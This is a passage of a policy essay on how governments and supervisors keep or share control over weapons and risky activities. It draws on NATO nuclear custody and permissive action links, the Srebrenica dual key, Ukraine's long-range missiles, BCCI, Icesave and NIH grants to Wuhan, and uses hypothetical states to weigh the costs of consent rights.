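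In February 2023 NORAD tracked an unidentified object that drifted from Alaska into the Yukon, slowly enough for Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Joe Biden to speak by telephone before deciding. Trudeau said he ordered the shootdown, and Biden authorised American aircraft to take part. Fighters from both countries went up, and the leaders left the choice of aircraft to NORAD. An American F-22 destroyed the object on 11 February.

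This was an easy test, because nobody was likely to retaliate and the object carried no passengers. Biden said a few days later that the object was most likely a balloon belonging to a company, hobbyists or researchers, but searchers never found the wreckage to confirm this. If he was right, both governments agreed to fire a missile at something harmless, which shows how little protection a second approval gives when both leaders rely on the same radar picture.

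### Two keys for air strikes in Bosnia

In 1993 the UN Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other Bosnian towns "safe areas" and sent lightly armed peacekeepers to deter attacks on them. NATO aircraft could support these troops only if both NATO and the UN agreed, an arrangement called the "dual key". NATO commanders decided for NATO, and the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, decided for the UN. In early 1994 he let his civilian envoy, Yasushi Akashi, approve close air support, meaning strikes on forces attacking UN troops, but he kept tighter control over wider air strikes.

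The UN had good reason to want NATO to need its consent for air strikes. Its soldiers were spread across territory that Bosnian Serb forces controlled or surrounded, so they were exposed to retaliation if NATO bombed. In May 1995 NATO aircraft struck an ammunition depot near the Bosnian Serb headquarters at Pale, and the Serbs took several hundred peacekeepers hostage. UN commanders then ordered that the safety of their personnel take priority over carrying out the mandate.

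Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica on 6 July. Thom Karremans, who commanded the Dutch battalion there, asked for close air support, but UN staff in Sarajevo turned down his first requests, partly because they treated air power as a last resort. On 9 July Akashi and the UN force commander, the French general Bernard Janvier, warned the Serbs that an attack on a new Dutch blocking position would bring air strikes. The Serbs advanced on it the next evening. Janvier discussed the request for air support with his staff in Zagreb while NATO aircraft were in the air. As darkness fell, he put off the decision until morning.

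On 11 July the Dutch in the enclave expected heavy air strikes at dawn, but their superiors were waiting for a new request. The aircraft circled until they had to leave to refuel. Janvier and Akashi approved close air support at about noon, and the first bombs fell at about 2:40 p.m., when the town was already falling. The Serbs threatened to kill the Dutch soldiers they were holding. The Dutch defence minister, Joris Voorhoeve, then called Akashi's office to ask it to stop the strikes because they endangered his troops, and Akashi complied. Over the following days, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys.

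Kofi Annan, by then Secretary-General, examined these decisions in his 1999 report to the General Assembly, *The Fall of Srebrenica*. He concluded that close air support had clearly been justified, even on a narrow reading of the mandate, because Serb tanks were firing at Dutch observation posts days before the town fell. He attributed the UN's reluctance to fears of entering the war on one side, endangering aid deliveries, provoking reprisals against its troops, and being unable to stop NATO once the bombing began. Annan had run the UN's peacekeeping department in 1995, so he was partly judging himself, which makes his criticism of the UN more credible. Nobody can know whether earlier strikes would have saved the town. The blocking force was small, and the Serbs might have kept advancing under limited bombing.

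An organisation held the second key, so this case differs from giving one to a partner government. Akashi had no army or voters of his own, and he depended on soldiers whose governments could withdraw them or telephone him. Voorhoeve's call in effect let the Netherlands stop a strike, though no resolution had given it that authority. France and Britain, which had also had soldiers among the hostages, had similar reasons for caution. More governments could therefore prevent or end a strike than the two formal keys suggested.

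### What changed by the end of August

On 21 July, ministers from the main troop-contributing countries and their allies met in London and agreed to respond to any attack on Goražde, another safe area, with a large air campaign. Within days, Boutros-Ghali transferred the UN's authority over air strikes from civilian officials to General Janvier, and NATO extended the threat to the other remaining safe areas. When a mortar attack killed about 40 people at a Sarajevo market on 28 August, Janvier was away, so the UN commander in Bosnia, the British general Rupert Smith, approved air strikes for the UN in his place. NATO's regional commander, Admiral Leighton Smith, approved them for NATO, and heavy bombing began early on 30 August.

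Moving the key from a diplomat to soldiers probably saved hours, but earlier decisions and troop withdrawals made consent much more likely. Janvier was a soldier too, and he had been the hesitant one on 10 July. Since then, the governments that supplied the troops had settled much of the question in London, so the key-holder no longer had to guess whether they would support him. Britain had also withdrawn its soldiers from Goražde, and Rupert Smith made sure they were out before the bombing started. With fewer potential hostages, the UN had less to lose by agreeing.

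### What a consent right costs

Time matters most when the partner broadly agrees with the major power. London could answer weeks before Hiroshima, and officials had hours to telephone about the object over the Yukon. In Srebrenica, the request had to pass through Sarajevo and Zagreb while the front line moved. A government that grants a consent right should compare the longest the partner could realistically take to answer, including a cabinet meeting, with the time the danger allows. If the partner could take too long, the government should ask it to agree beforehand to action in specified cases, as Chrétien did.

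A partner exposed to retaliation is more likely to refuse consent, even if it judges the danger correctly. Britain feared Soviet reprisals against its cities, and the UN feared for its soldiers. These fears were reasonable and sincere, so better intelligence would not have removed them. The major power can sometimes reduce the partner's exposure, for instance by moving vulnerable troops or promising to defend the partner. Otherwise, it should expect the partner to refuse in the most dangerous cases, which are usually the ones where it wanted the partner's help.

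The rule for silence is easier to choose because the drafters can settle it in a sentence. Suppose Tessen always judges correctly but fails to answer in time one time in ten. If silence counts as refusal, Orland loses 0.8 units a year, a tenth of the 8 units that its officer's closures prevent. If silence counts as consent, a tenth of the needless closures go ahead, which adds a loss of only 0.05 units. Treating silence as refusal also gives the hostile fleet a reason to cut Tessen's telephone cable before sailing.

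If silence counts as consent, Orland could abuse the rule in a different way by sending its request at three in the morning and allowing two minutes for a reply. The treaty would need to set a minimum waiting period and require proof that a named officer in Tessen had received the message. Silence should have counted as refusal for the atomic bomb, because a mistaken attack could not be undone and a cut cable should not have been enough to authorize one. The Quebec Agreement required consent but set no deadline, so if London had not replied, the Americans could not have used the bomb without breaking the agreement.

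## Letting a partner hold the weapon while keeping the decision

The Quebec Agreement gave Britain a say over the atomic bomb but no physical control of it. By the end of the 1950s several of America's European allies, by contrast, had American bombs hanging under their aircraft, on airfields that their own troops guarded, but had no right to use them.

NATO's leaders agreed in December 1957 to keep stocks of American nuclear warheads in Europe. In a war, the United States would release them to allied forces, which would already have the aircraft, missiles and trained crews. Until then, American law required the United States to keep possession of the warheads. That was easy while they were in American depots. But NATO feared a surprise attack on its airfields, so it kept some allied aircraft armed with nuclear bombs and ready to take off within minutes. Once a bomb was under an allied aircraft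 with an allied pilot standing by, it was unclear in what sense the United States still possessed it.

### What the inspectors found

In late 1960 five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, inspected more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Their chairman, Chet Holifield, reported to President Kennedy the following February in a letter that called the system of custody "fictional" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). At a closed hearing he said more bluntly that the United States had, for all practical purposes, turned custody over to friendly nations, and that "it was just a token custody on our part" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Executive Session*, 1962). He worried about spies and saboteurs, and about a "Colonel's Revolt", in which rebellious officers seized the weapons.

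The State Department's 1961 *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records how Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described one airfield. Two armed F-84F fighter-bombers stood inside a fence, ready to leave within five minutes. Four guards stood outside the fence. Inside it, one American serviceman had custody of both bombs, while an American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room. The allied force could have taken off with the bombs if it wanted to. At another base, a congressman had found the American "key" hanging on a control-room wall.

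According to one later account, the inspectors asked a young American sentry at a German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly started his engine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist travelling with the group, told him to shoot the bomb.

Holifield's committee had a reason to emphasize the dangers, since it wanted Congress to have more say over the weapons. But a State Department observer who toured the bases in April 1962 reached much the same conclusion. His report, *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), says that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to the weapons already fitted to aircraft and missiles. On a German base, the American beside each armed aircraft carried a pistol, which he could use only to defend his life or when the Germans asked him to. He was paired with a German guard, who had a machine pistol, under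 safety rules that required two people near a bomb at all times so that each could watch the other.

The observer found the best American protection in the storage areas, where Americans controlled the gate. But the warheads for the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey were almost always on the missiles, at launch sites where the host country's troops controlled entry. A Jupiter could be in the air within fifteen minutes, while the American plan for removing all the warheads from one country needed 45 hours, assuming enough cargo aircraft were available. The United States therefore had no realistic chance of taking back its authority in time.

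In August 1961, lawyers at the State and Defense Departments defended the arrangements partly on the ground that Americans controlled access to the weapons, but the observer found that the Air Force's custodians did not. Wallace Bennett, a senator who had been on the 1960 trip, thought that local pressures could gradually weaken American custody until little of it remained except on paper.

No ally is known to have tried to take a bomb, and Holifield acknowledged in 1962 that security had improved greatly since his visit. Still, the observer assumed that a commander in danger of being overrun would use everything he had, and it is reasonable to worry that loyal officers would do so as well as rebellious ones.

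### A lock that needs a code

Agnew suggested an electronic lock on the weapon itself, with Americans holding the master control. The laboratories quickly built one, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO's commands, American or allied. The locks became known as permissive action links.

*Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962) contains the order and Wiesner's advice on it. Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, from easiest to hardest: stopping one deranged person, satisfying the legal and political demand for American control, preventing troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or battle, and keeping a weapon useless after a foreign power had seized it. He thought the equipment available in 1962 would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by the forces holding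 the weapons. It could not fully achieve the last aim, which would require the weapon to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

Kennedy chose the largest of five lock programmes, which would take until August 1964 and cost about $23 million. The smallest would have covered only the Jupiters and the allied aircraft on alert, for $2.9 million, by June 1963. Kennedy didn't hold weapons back until the locks were ready. The *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records his decision to resume sending weapons to allied forces, which he made a month before he ordered the locks.

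The lock interrupts the weapon's arming sequence. When the president authorises the weapon's use, a headquarters sends a number to the American team at the base. The team enters it, the lock closes the circuit, and the allied crew can use the weapon. Without the number, the crew can carry and drop the bomb but should not be able to set off a nuclear explosion. The 1962 programme also included cruder devices. Some bombs got a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. For some short-range missiles and shells, the Americans would keep the plugs in safes that destroyed their contents if anyone forced the safes open.

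The earliest combination locks had three digits. A thief trying one number every ten seconds could try all 1,000 in under three hours, so the lock did little more than delay the thief until the weapon could be recovered. Later models used six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. If a six-digit lock allowed ten guesses (an invented limit), a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code. Designers also moved the lock from the outside of the weapon to deep inside it, so that tampering would leave the weapon useless until a factory rebuilt it.

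These locks control only the release of a weapon. They can't recover a stolen bomb, stop the thief from studying it or extracting the nuclear material, or make an ally fly a mission. Once Americans have unlocked a bomb and the aircraft has left, the lock can't control where the pilot takes it. The protection also depends on who is allowed to hold the code. Wiesner pointed out that Washington could give the code to the American custodian at the base if circumstances demanded it, which would return the weapon to its earlier state of readiness and control.

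The programme went slowly, even though the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it priority over almost everything else. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus, the American defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons in Europe still had no coded lock. Fitting the remaining locks took two more years.

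### Always and never

The soldiers who resisted the locks had a serious argument. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Holifield's committee that American forces could in effect be "disarmed" by a device the government had rushed into service. In a nuclear war, the headquarters that held the codes might be destroyed first. Holifield shared the concern about communications, having found a base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. His committee wanted locks where allies had physical access to the weapons but saw no need for them on American ships.

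Leaders want a nuclear weapon always to work when they order its use and never to work otherwise, and most measures that help with one make the other harder. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Keeping the code in the capital makes misuse less likely but leaves the weapon useless if the capital is destroyed. If the officer on the spot has the code, the weapon can still be used after such an attack, but misuse is more likely. An article in War on the Rocks argues that no command system can fully reconcile the flexibility that war requires with tight control.

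Air defence was the hardest case. In the late 1950s the Americans considered supplying Britain's Royal Air Force with nuclear rockets for shooting down Soviet bombers. The Department of Defense saw that pilots might have to fire them before the president could authorise a transfer, and suggested "control without physical custody", under which he would give his authorisation in advance. That would have kept the rockets useful, but the president would have set the conditions for their use instead of deciding each case.

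Whether a lock is worth having depends on how much harm an unauthorised use of the weapon would do. Suppose Orland puts coded locks on the mines in Tessen's depot, and the code fails to arrive in one out of ten real attacks. With the earlier numbers, that adds 1 unit of expected harm a year. A needless closure does 5 units, so the locks are worth having only if they prevent at least one unauthorised closure every five years. If an unauthorised use did 1,000 units of harm, as setting off an atomic bomb might, locks that added the same 1 unit a year would need to prevent only one such use every thousand years. A government can therefore be right to lock its bombs and leave its mines unlocked, even when it trusts the same partner with both.

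### Two keys for the Thor missiles

Britain had a more balanced arrangement for the 60 Thor missiles it operated from 1959 to 1963. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain owned the missiles and supplied the crews, while the warheads stayed in "full United States ownership, custody and control". Launching was "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments", but the agreement did not specify how they would reach that decision or how quickly. A minister assured Parliament of special arrangements for rapid consultation but declined to give details (Hansard, 1958).

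The equipment enforced the joint decision. An RAF officer needed his own key to launch a missile, and an American officer had a separate key to arm its warhead, so either could prevent a nuclear strike by withholding his key. Time described newspaper photographs of an American major with keys hanging from his neck, and of the lock they fitted, marked "War" and "Peace".

Britain thus had a veto backed by a physical device. The United States could stop a launch without cancelling the agreement, because the American officer could refuse on the spot. Cancelling would have been far too slow in a crisis, since neither country could leave for the first five years, and leaving after that required six months' notice. An owner can commit to a long treaty and still keep quick control if each use requires the owner to act first.

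But a key works only if people respect it. The Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey had a similar arrangement. An American officer wore the keys that allowed fuelling and final preparation, and a separate firing key stayed in a safe until an authenticated order arrived from NATO's headquarters. The State Department observer thought that a determined group could get the American officer out of the way, reach the wiring and launch anyway. Replacing his keys with a combination lock would only have delayed the group.

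Yet the Jupiters had one safeguard that the aircraft lacked. A small staff of American officers at NATO's headquarters calculated the flight settings for each target, and presumably nobody at the launch sites knew how to aim at anything else. The observer concluded that rebels who seized a Jupiter would probably find it useless in a civil war. They might still have fired it at its preset target in the Soviet Union.

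Wiesner regarded the Thor missiles in Britain as one of the few cases in which the Americans were following the law. Part of the reason may have been that Britain was stable and had its own bombs, so it had little reason to steal any. The same two-key system would have been a weaker safeguard in a country where the army might turn on the government. Kennedy evidently did not want to depend on the keys alone for the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. During the Cuban missile crisis, he had the Joint Chiefs instruct American officers to destroy or disable them if anyone tried to fire them without his authority.

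### Who can approve the use of American bombs in Europe now

The United States still keeps nuclear bombs in Europe for allied pilots. It doesn't confirm where, but researchers generally list Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and estimate about 100 bombs in all. The bombs are now in underground vaults, and NATO no longer keeps them on aircraft waiting to take off.

According to NATO's published account, a nuclear mission needs explicit political approval from its Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. The group includes every NATO member except France and decides by consensus. An American bomb cannot be used without the president's authorisation, because American personnel hold the weapons and the codes.

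A host state can keep its own aircraft on the ground, since the pilots answer to their national government. It can also object in the Nuclear Planning Group or ask the United States to take the bombs away, although that would take time. But it can't stop the president from using American weapons elsewhere. At a meeting in Athens in 1962, the United States and Britain promised to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances allowed, which leaves them plenty of room to act alone. The need for the group's approval is therefore best understood as a rule about what NATO does together, not as a European veto over the American arsenal.

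The legal position rests on a distinction much like the one that troubled Holifield. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to accept them or control over them. The United States has long held that storing bombs for an ally's use is not a transfer, and that the treaty would no longer apply after a decision to go to war. Critics reply that training a country's pilots to drop the bombs defeats the treaty's purpose. Whatever its legal merit, the American position is easier to believe today than in 1960, because the bombs are now locked and no longer kept on the runway.

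In July 2016, Turkey came close to what Holifield had feared when part of its army tried to overthrow the government. The authorities cut outside power to Incirlik air base, where researchers believe the United States stores bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander on suspicion of helping the plotters. There is no public evidence that anyone went near the vaults. If someone had, a coded lock would have given Washington time to respond, which it would not have had with bombs mounted on Turkish aircraft.

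### France's offer and Russia's weapons in Belarus

France has never supplied weapons for NATO's nuclear sharing, and it has chosen a simpler way to involve its neighbours. In a speech at the Île Longue submarine base in March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron offered European partners a role in French nuclear exercises and raised the possibility of temporarily basing French nuclear-armed aircraft on their territory. He named eight interested countries, including Germany, Poland and Britain. He ruled out sharing the final decision, which stays with the French president alone.

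Under this plan, French pilots would fly French aircraft with French weapons. A host could refuse to let them in or ask them to leave, and an adversary would have more airfields to worry about. But the host would never hold a weapon, so France would not need to lock it out. The drawback is that the host would depend entirely on whoever governs France. French voters are due to choose a new president in 2027, and hosting the aircraft would give a German or Polish government no more power over that president's decision.

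Russia's arrangement with Belarus looks more like NATO's. President Vladimir Putin announced in March 2023 that Russia would station smaller nuclear weapons there but would not hand over control of them. He compared this with what the United States does in Europe. Russia had already supplied Iskander missile launchers and helped adapt Belarusian aircraft, and it trained Belarusian crews. The Belarusian leader, Alexander Lukashenko, has claimed he would have a say in any use of the weapons.

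In December 2024, Lukashenko publicly asked Putin for Oreshnik missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads, on the condition that Belarus would choose the targets. Putin agreed but said the missiles would belong to Russia's strategic forces. A year later, Russia announced that the system was on duty in Belarus. The right to choose targets gives Belarus little control if Russian crews operate the missiles and Moscow decides whether to fire, though it raises Lukashenko's prestige at home.

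Much less is public about the physical control of these weapons than about the control of NATO's. Satellite images show new construction at a depot in central Belarus, but outside analysts have been unable to confirm that warheads are there, and nobody outside the two governments knows what locks they would have. Putin's statement that Russia keeps control is plausible, since he would have little reason to give it away, but it comes from an interested party, as did the American lawyers' memorandum of 1961.

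### Ukraine's long-range missiles

A government can also keep a say over a weapon it has given away. The United States supplied Ukraine with ATACMS, ballistic missiles with a range of up to about 300 kilometres. Ukrainian soldiers had them in their own launchers, and no American officer held a key needed to fire them.

At first, President Joe Biden's administration controlled the missiles by refusing Ukraine permission to fire them into Russia, partly because it feared escalation. Ukraine complied because it needed further supplies. Biden relented in November 2024, and within days Ukraine hit an ammunition depot in Russia's Bryansk region.

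After Donald Trump took office, permission became harder to get. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the Pentagon had been reviewing requests for long-range strikes since the spring, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the final decision, and that the review had blocked at least one planned attack with ATACMS. The review also applied to Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile, because Ukraine relied on American data to aim it. Washington could therefore restrict a weapon that another country had built and donated. It had already stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week that March.

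In October the newspaper reported that the decision had moved from Hegseth to the American commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich, and that Ukraine had then struck a Russian chemical plant with Storm Shadows. Trump called the report false and said the United States had nothing to do with the missiles. The reporting relied largely on unnamed officials, so the exact procedure is uncertain. But in November Ukraine announced that it had again fired ATACMS into Russia, which fits the account of a lifted restriction.

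This control covered only the weapons for which Ukraine depended on the United States. Throughout 2025 Ukraine struck Russian oil refineries with drones it built itself. On 1 June it attacked Russian bomber bases with drones smuggled in on lorries, reportedly without telling Washington beforehand. The United States could decide whether its missiles hit a particular target in Russia, but not whether Ukraine attacked Russia at all. Each refusal also gave Ukraine another reason to build its own missiles.

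### Something the owner can still withhold

An owner keeps the decision to use a weapon only if the partner needs something that the owner can still withhold at the time of use, such as a code, a key or a set of coordinates. Remote access to an AI model works the same way, because the company running the model can switch off access. At the alert airfields of 1960, the Americans relied on ownership, a law and a guard with a pistol, but the allied pilots needed nothing more from them to take off.

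The owner must also be able to react before the partner can replace the missing piece. Suppose Orland could retrieve its mines in three days. If Tessen's engineers would need ten days to get round the locks, Orland keeps the decision, but if they would need only one, the locks just delay its loss. Orland should measure how long the locks would last by giving its own engineers a locked mine and timing them, and should repeat the test every few years because Tessen's engineers will improve.

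The owner must also be willing to withhold what the partner needs. Cutting off Tessen's radar data would stop Tessen from mining the strait, but it would also leave the crews who protect Orland's ports without that data. A code that only arms the mines is better to withhold, because Orland can refuse it without weakening the rest of the defence.

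## Checking a partner that controls the information

Orland can test how long a lock on a mine would hold by having its own engineers try to break one, but it cannot test this way a judgement that Tessen's officials make in their own offices from records only they hold. Bank supervisors have relied on one another's judgements in this way since the 1970s, because a country that admits a foreign bank usually leaves much of the supervision to the bank's home country. A government that pays for research in a foreign laboratory is in a similar position.

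### How the Basel Concordat divided the work

A bank's home state is where it has its legal base and its main supervisor. A host state is one where it operates through a branch or a local company. After the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974 and left foreign banks with losses, supervisors from the leading economies formed a committee at Basel. The committee's *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975) set out guidelines for supervising a bank's foreign offices together. This agreement became known as the Concordat, and the committee replaced it with its *Principles for the Supervision of Banks’ Foreign Establishments* (1983).

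Under the 1983 text, the home authority is mainly responsible for a branch's solvency, meaning whether the bank's assets exceed its debts. A branch is legally part of its bank, so it is only as sound as the whole bank. The host authority mainly watches liquidity, meaning whether the branch has the cash to pay its debts on time. A subsidiary is a separate company under the host's law, so the host has a larger role.

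| Foreign office | Who mainly supervises solvency | Who mainly supervises liquidity |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | Home state | Host state |
| Subsidiary | Both | Host state |
| Joint venture | State where it is incorporated | State where it is incorporated |

Under the Concordat, a host that considered the home authority's supervision inadequate was supposed to discourage the bank from operating on its territory, or forbid it to do so if the host had the power. But the Concordat was only a set of recommendations, and the committee recognised that secrecy laws could keep a supervisor from seeing a bank's foreign business.

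### BCCI, a bank that nobody supervised as a whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated in more than 60 countries, largely through two companies. According to the minister who opened a Commons debate on the bank, one was registered in Luxembourg and had 47 branches in 13 countries, and the other was registered in the Cayman Islands and had 63 branches in 28 countries (Hansard 1992). Neither company did much business where it was registered, and BCCI's managers ran the group from London.

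*The Regulators*, a chapter of the 1992 US Senate report on BCCI by John Kerry and Hank Brown, describes how each supervisor could regard the bank as another supervisor's responsibility. Luxembourg did not supervise the whole group because BCCI did no banking there, and the Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed. The Bank of England, which supervised British banks at the time, treated BCCI as a foreign bank that was mainly the responsibility of the other two.

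BCCI also split its audits between two firms until its last years, which can make it easier to hide bad loans. Suppose the Luxembourg company has lent 100 to a borrower who will never repay. It can sell the loan to the Cayman company at full price before its own auditors arrive, then buy it back before the Cayman company's auditors do, so each company's accounts look sound when its auditors examine them.

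In the spring of 1990 the accountants Price Waterhouse, who by then audited all of BCCI, told the Bank of England about large losses and evidence of fraud there. The Bank let BCCI stay open and agreed that Abu Dhabi, whose government and ruling family were the main shareholders, would cover the losses and that Price Waterhouse would certify the accounts for another year. BCCI moved its headquarters, senior staff and records to Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi later kept many of the documents and 18 important witnesses from American investigators. The Bank also withheld details of BCCI's hidden stake in an American bank from the US Federal Reserve, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

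The Bank of England closed BCCI, which had about a million depositors, on 5 July 1991, after Price Waterhouse reported that it could not tell how far the fraud extended and as a Manhattan prosecutor was preparing an indictment. Hidden information explains only part of the failure, because each supervisor was also protecting its own country. For more than a year, the Bank knew enough to act but wanted to avoid a collapse in London, and in 1991 the Federal Reserve wanted Abu Dhabi's money to prop up the American bank.

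### What Bingham found

The British government asked a senior judge, Sir Thomas Bingham, to examine how the Bank had supervised BCCI. In his *Inquiry into the Supervision of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International* (1992), Bingham wrote that if the Bank could not find out how a group did its business, it was "not only entitled but obliged" to refuse a licence. He found that the Bank had not pursued the truth about BCCI rigorously enough. He thought its usual methods worked well with honest bankers, but that BCCI needed more suspicious supervisors. Above all, he considered that governments should outlaw banking structures that deny supervisors a clear view.

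Ministers saw the affair differently. Major (1993), in *Mr Major's Comments on BCCI*, blamed "a gigantic and monstrous criminal fraud" rather than poor regulation. The minister in the Commons debate added that BCCI had been profitable in 1979, when the new licensing law was passing through Parliament, and that Bingham found no concrete evidence of malpractice at that date. Both points are fair, but they don't answer Bingham's main criticism. BCCI's structure was visible from the start, and the Bank could have refused a licence because of it without proving theft. Bingham would only speculate about how much an earlier refusal would have changed.

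Depositors found it hard to make the Bank pay for its mistakes. More than 6,000 of them sued it in 1993 for about £550 million (House of Lords, *Three Rivers District Council*, 2001). British law protected the Bank from negligence claims, so they had to allege that its officials had acted in bad faith. They abandoned the case in 2005.

### What host states gained in 1992

Three months before Bingham's report appeared, the Basel Committee had turned some of its own recommendations into rules that supervisors in the leading economies expected one another to follow. Under its *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992), an international bank must have a home supervisor that can in practice oversee its worldwide business. Home and host supervisors must both consent before the bank opens an office abroad, and home supervisors must be able to gather information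 from their banks' foreign offices. A host supervisor that finds any of these standards unmet may restrict the bank or keep it out. If it admits the bank anyway, it must adequately supervise the local offices itself.

These standards would have given Britain firm grounds for refusing BCCI, but they gave a host only limited information about a bank it had already let in. They gave information rights mainly to the home supervisor, which could examine its bank's branches abroad. The host had no matching right to examine the head office, on which a branch's solvency depends. The committee also concluded that it could not yet write a minimum standard for how much supervisors should tell each other, so the host depended on what the home supervisor chose to share.

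The United States went further with a 1991 law that let the Federal Reserve examine any American office of a foreign bank and demand access to information as a condition of entry. Kerry and Brown pointed out that a gap remained, because a bank based entirely in a lax jurisdiction would still have a central regulator on paper.

### Icesave and a guarantee fund that could not pay

European law took away much of what hosts had gained, at least for branches. In the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), a licence from the home state covers branches in every member country, so a host can't refuse them. The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013) sets out these rules and describes how an Icelandic bank used them.

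Landsbanki opened an online savings branch in Britain in October 2006 under the name Icesave. Between February and April 2008, worried British savers rushed to withdraw their money. On 29 May, Landsbanki began taking deposits through a new branch in Amsterdam. By October, about 300,000 people in Britain had roughly £4.5 billion in Icesave, and about 125,000 in the Netherlands had roughly €1.7 billion.

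The host supervisors had some warning. From the spring of 2008 the British regulator pressed Landsbanki to move the accounts into a British subsidiary, which would have had to hold its own assets against the deposits. Landsbanki needed that money elsewhere, and the talks were unfinished when it failed. The Dutch central bank later said it could not have kept Icesave out, and its president told a parliamentary inquiry that Icelandic officials had misled him, though he had an interest in defending his own conduct. Britain and the Netherlands had also let Landsbanki join their deposit-guarantee schemes to top up the Icelandic guarantee. This protected savers but gave them less reason to ask whether the bank was sound.

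On 3 October the British regulator issued an order that in effect froze the London branch's assets. The websites stopped working on 6 October, and Landsbanki collapsed the next day. The British government then froze the bank's British assets under an anti-terrorism law. Britain repaid retail savers in full, and the Netherlands repaid savers up to €100,000 each.

Iceland's guarantee fund was supposed to cover roughly the first €20,000 for each saver. By law it had to hold at least 1 percent of the deposits it guaranteed. If Landsbanki had held a third of those deposits (a hypothetical share) and had failed alone, the fund could have repaid about 3 percent of what it owed. But 93 percent of Iceland's commercial banking sector had failed by March 2009, and the fund could repay only about 1 percent if nearly the whole sector failed. The 1 percent rule was in a published statute, so British and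 Dutch officials could have done this calculation before Icesave took its first deposit.

Britain and the Netherlands asked Iceland to pay, but Icelandic voters rejected two repayment agreements in referendums. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces European Economic Area law in Iceland, then took the country to court. With the European Commission's support, it argued that a state must ensure that savers receive the guaranteed minimum, using public money as a last resort. Iceland replied that it only had to set up and supervise a scheme that banks paid for, and that a state guarantee would encourage banks to take risks and could bankrupt the country. The EFTA Court dismissed the case in January 2013. Sanchez-Graells, in *A bunch of perfectly useless deposit-guarantee schemes will do*, complained that the ruling made deposit guarantees much less effective.

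Britain and the Netherlands recovered the money they had advanced, because Iceland's parliament had put depositors ahead of Landsbanki's other creditors the day before the collapse. But the last payment didn't come until early 2016. The EU has since rewritten its rules on deposit guarantees, and Brussels Report notes that the 2013 ruling would not bind the EU's own court if Iceland joined.

Who pays also affects how hard a supervisor works before anything goes wrong. Suppose Iceland's supervisor could cut the chance of a collapse from 10 percent to 2 percent with an effort that costs 3 units, and a collapse does 100 units of harm. The effort prevents 8 units of expected harm, so it is worth making. If Iceland bears only a share s of the harm, though, its own gain is 8s, and the effort pays only if

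8s > 3, so s > 3/8

With three-quarters of the harm falling abroad, s is 1/4 and the supervisor does too little. But Iceland also bore a great deal of the harm, since its economy collapsed along with its banks, so indifference to foreigners can't fully explain why its supervisor did too little. Investigators for Iceland's parliament found in 2010 that the supervisor had too few staff and was too timid with the banks, problems that better incentives would not have fixed quickly.

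### Laboratory notebooks in Wuhan

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had even less direct access to the facts. It gave grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied viruses in wildlife, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to laboratories, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH had an agreement with EcoHealth but none with the institute, which answered to the Chinese government.

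In January 2023 the US health department's inspector general published an audit of three of these grants, worth about $8 million, including $1.8 million for eight partner organisations. NIH had decided that the research did not need the outside review that applied to the riskiest pathogen work. But it required EcoHealth to stop and tell NIH at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. This condition was objective, but only the people in the laboratory could see whether it had been met.

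EcoHealth's progress report for the last year of the first grant was due in September 2019. NIH did not follow up for nearly two years and received it in August 2021. NIH then concluded that virus growth in one experiment had passed the limit. EcoHealth disputed this and said it had already reported the result in 2018. NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files, and EcoHealth forwarded the request, but the institute never supplied them, so NIH could not check the experiment against the original records.

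NIH ended the institute's part of the grant in August 2022. In 2023 the health department barred the institute from American funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five. NIH had already cancelled the whole grant in April 2020, amid public accusations about the laboratory, but the auditors found that it had not followed its own procedures. NIH reinstated the grant within months and immediately suspended it.

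The audit isn't evidence about where COVID-19 came from, which is still unresolved. NIH has said the viruses in these experiments were too genetically distant from the pandemic virus to have become it. The missing notebooks are evidence that the monitoring failed, but not of what they contained.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, in China and other "countries of concern". The order also covers other countries with inadequate oversight, a test similar to the one the Basel Committee set for home supervisors in 1992. Within the United States, it suspended federally funded research of this kind at least until the White House replaced the existing safety policy. Officials had 120 days, until early September 2025, to write the replacement, but they missed the deadline and the suspension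 continued.

Since 2024, NIH's own grant terms have also required foreign partners to give the main grant-holder copies of their notebooks and data at least once a year. In May 2025, NIH announced that it would make no new awards that passed money through to foreign laboratories until it had a system in which those laboratories received money from NIH and answered to it directly.

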